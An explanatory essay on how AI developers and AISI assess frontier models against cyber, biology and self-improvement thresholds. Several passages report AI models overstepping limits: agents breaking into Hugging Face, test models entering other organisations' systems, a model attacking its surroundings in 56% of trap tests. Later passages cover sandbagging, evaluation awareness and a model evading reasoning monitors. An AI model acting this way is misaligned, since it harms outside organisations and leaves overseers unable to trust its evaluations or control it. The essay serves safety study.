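OpenAI's cyber ratings changed three times in seven months. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. OpenAI describes a High model as one that can either develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws (zero-days), or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, was Critical. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical.

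A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only the goal.

In August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra could do either of these things, though it had not shown that Astra could. So it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and it had monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of danger. Ng, by contrast, saw no path to dangerous AI in 2015 and concluded that he need not work on the problem.

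The September rating rested on positive evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests by experts, it also broke the security of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

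All of this information comes from OpenAI. The company had a commercial reason to rate Astra lower, since it delayed parts of the release and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. But a reputation for strong abilities also attracts customers, so the company's incentives are not enough to determine how far to trust the rating.

Evidence from outside OpenAI supports this. AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months earlier, so an evaluator who saw it stop halfway might have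 overestimated the time left before a model finished. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

An attacker can use a model that often fails, because it only has to succeed once. If each attempt has a 3 in 10 chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. That assumes a failed attempt has no consequences, which was true in AISI's simulation but isn't true on a defended network. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started inside it. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

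Failing a test that is easier than the real harm, like this one, is useful evidence that a model can't cause the harm, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can. When a test is harder than the real harm, failure is the weaker evidence. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before the equipment. Its failure was therefore almost no evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself. The later version finished this simulation too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

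Tests on real software avoid some of these problems. In November, Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI also rates Critical, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed them as highly severe and began to repair them. The ability to find such flaws can also help defenders, as it did here, but these results make it hard to call the ability distant.

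OpenAI therefore can no longer make an inability argument about Astra and cyberattacks, and has to argue that its safeguards work and that Astra behaves well. In tests using known tricks for getting round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, someone who made ten attempts would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI has further layers behind the refusals, including software that scans conversations and a programme for reviewing suspicious accounts. Astra's safety now depends on how well those layers work.

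### Biology

AI developers can't directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Instead, they ask it questions about laboratory work, have experts rate its plans, and watch novices try harmless tasks with its help. These tests leave so much doubt that companies have mostly declared their biology thresholds crossed as a precaution.

Anthropic did this first, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model passed its capability threshold. In June, OpenAI prepared for its models to reach the level it calls High capability in biology. In July, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

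Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. A model can therefore need strict safeguards while still being below the company's highest threshold. The tests have no scale for measuring how far below it a model is, so experts have to judge that.

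The best experiment on novices gave a reassuring result. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone while attempting laboratory tasks of the kind needed to work with viruses. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

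Those percentages represent four people and five people. A trial with so few successes can detect only a very large effect. The researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have reduced novices' chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The result counts against the idea that the chatbots of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists, but it is too imprecise to show that the chatbots didn't help.

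The trial's result will also become outdated as models improve. The participants used models from before GPT-5, and no comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. Practical skill may well improve more slowly than coding, since handling cells takes practice that no chatbot can supply. This is a reasonable guess, but the difference has not been measured. The trial is even weaker evidence about CB-2, because the people who might make a new weapon would not be novices.

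### AI research

Thresholds for AI research bear most directly on takeoff, and companies were slowest to reach them. As of October 2026, no developer is known to have declared that it had crossed one. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

That changed on 17 November, when OpenAI released two new models and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI rated the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both models were rated Critical for cyberattack and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra had been released eleven weeks earlier.

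A company could reach the High level in OpenAI's framework and remain well short of self-sustaining acceleration. The framework's 2025 version defined High as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. Critical required either a superhuman AI researcher or progress sustained for months at five times the 2024 pace.

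OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first *released* model at this level. A company uses its best models for its own research before releasing them, so the release date is a poor guide to when the company reached a research threshold. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which figures a company must report.

One criterion for Anthropic's self-improvement threshold, according to Life.ru's *ИИ начал помогать создавать собственных преемников*, is that AI helps the company make two years' worth of progress in one. In a stock market filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned that future models may soon reach the threshold. It had not found that any current model had done so, but was still evaluating the data. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that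 the company admitted it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately and might miss the next one.

A threshold defined by results measures what people care about, but it gives no advance warning. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled tomorrow and it needed six months of data to be sure, by then it would have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, with safeguards meant for slower progress. A test of ability could give a warning beforehand, but only if people knew which abilities produce the acceleration.

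### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be attacking practice targets. They did not include Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, its highest level. So a serious intrusion happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, and it involved models that OpenAI would have described as at least one level lower.

The Critical threshold may be too high to mark where serious harm begins. But the thresholds also describe what one model can do, and the harm in July depended as well on many agents working together without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI concluded from later testing that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. A model that is some way below a threshold when tested alone may be much closer to causing harm when hundreds of copies work together.

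The incident also shows that danger can begin before a model is released, contrary to a common assumption. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for decisions about release, because that is when outsiders could get hold of a model. But good elicitation requires evaluators to remove safeguards, give the model powerful tools and try to draw out its most dangerous behavior. Near a threshold, the test itself can do harm, so the developer needs an argument for why running it is safe. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

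A model can also be better at cyberattack but less likely to attempt it. OpenAI built a test based on the incident, giving models a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the systems around them instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests. Astra, which is better at cyberattack, never did. On a similar test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. In 10,000 runs, that would be about 7 violations instead of about 550, though a developer running thousands of agents every day would still see some.

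OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported a series of incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Neither the cancelled release nor the pause required a finding that a model had crossed a new capability threshold.

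### When a low score is misleading

When AISI measures time horizons, it gives each model simple supporting software and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. In its simulated networks, it allows 100 million, and models were still improving at that limit. AISI keeps the time-horizon cap low because without it, the best models solve so many of the tasks that a horizon can't be calculated. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time but not the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too.

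The capped test is useful for comparing models over time, but it is very weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a determined attacker won't stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI says its figures understate what models can do. The danger is that someone will quote a capped horizon of, say, three hours as the model's limit. Harder tasks would solve the problem, and AISI is building networks with active defenders. But each new set of tasks takes months to build and check, and recent models have reached the top of the old sets about as quickly.

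More effort at elicitation may not help if a model detects that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. The model could then hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging and treated it as a hypothetical problem.

It has since become a standard topic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. Its scores on the biology tests for the High rating fell slightly. Zvi doubted that the model deserved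 a Critical rating in biology but wasn't confident, partly because it might have been sandbagging.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, and a slightly lower score can have ordinary causes. But awareness weakens the evidence even if the model never hides anything, because evaluators can't tell whether it did. Suppose a model goes through 100 traps like the one OpenAI built and never misbehaves. If it took all of them for real work, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3%. If it recognised 80 of them, only the other 20 count, and the rate could be as high as 14%. If it recognised all 100, the result is no evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking.

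Evaluators can still train a model on correct solutions and see whether its scores rise sharply, which makes an ability harder to hide. This helps support arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but it does little to support claims that a model will behave well, since a developer can't train a model to misbehave and then treat the result as how it would have behaved without that training.

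OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a measure that depends less on how a model chooses to act. Developers would agree on shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Before going beyond each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Perplexity would make models from different companies easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether a model can break into a power station. Somebody would still have to use the same kinds of test to work out which score corresponds to which danger.
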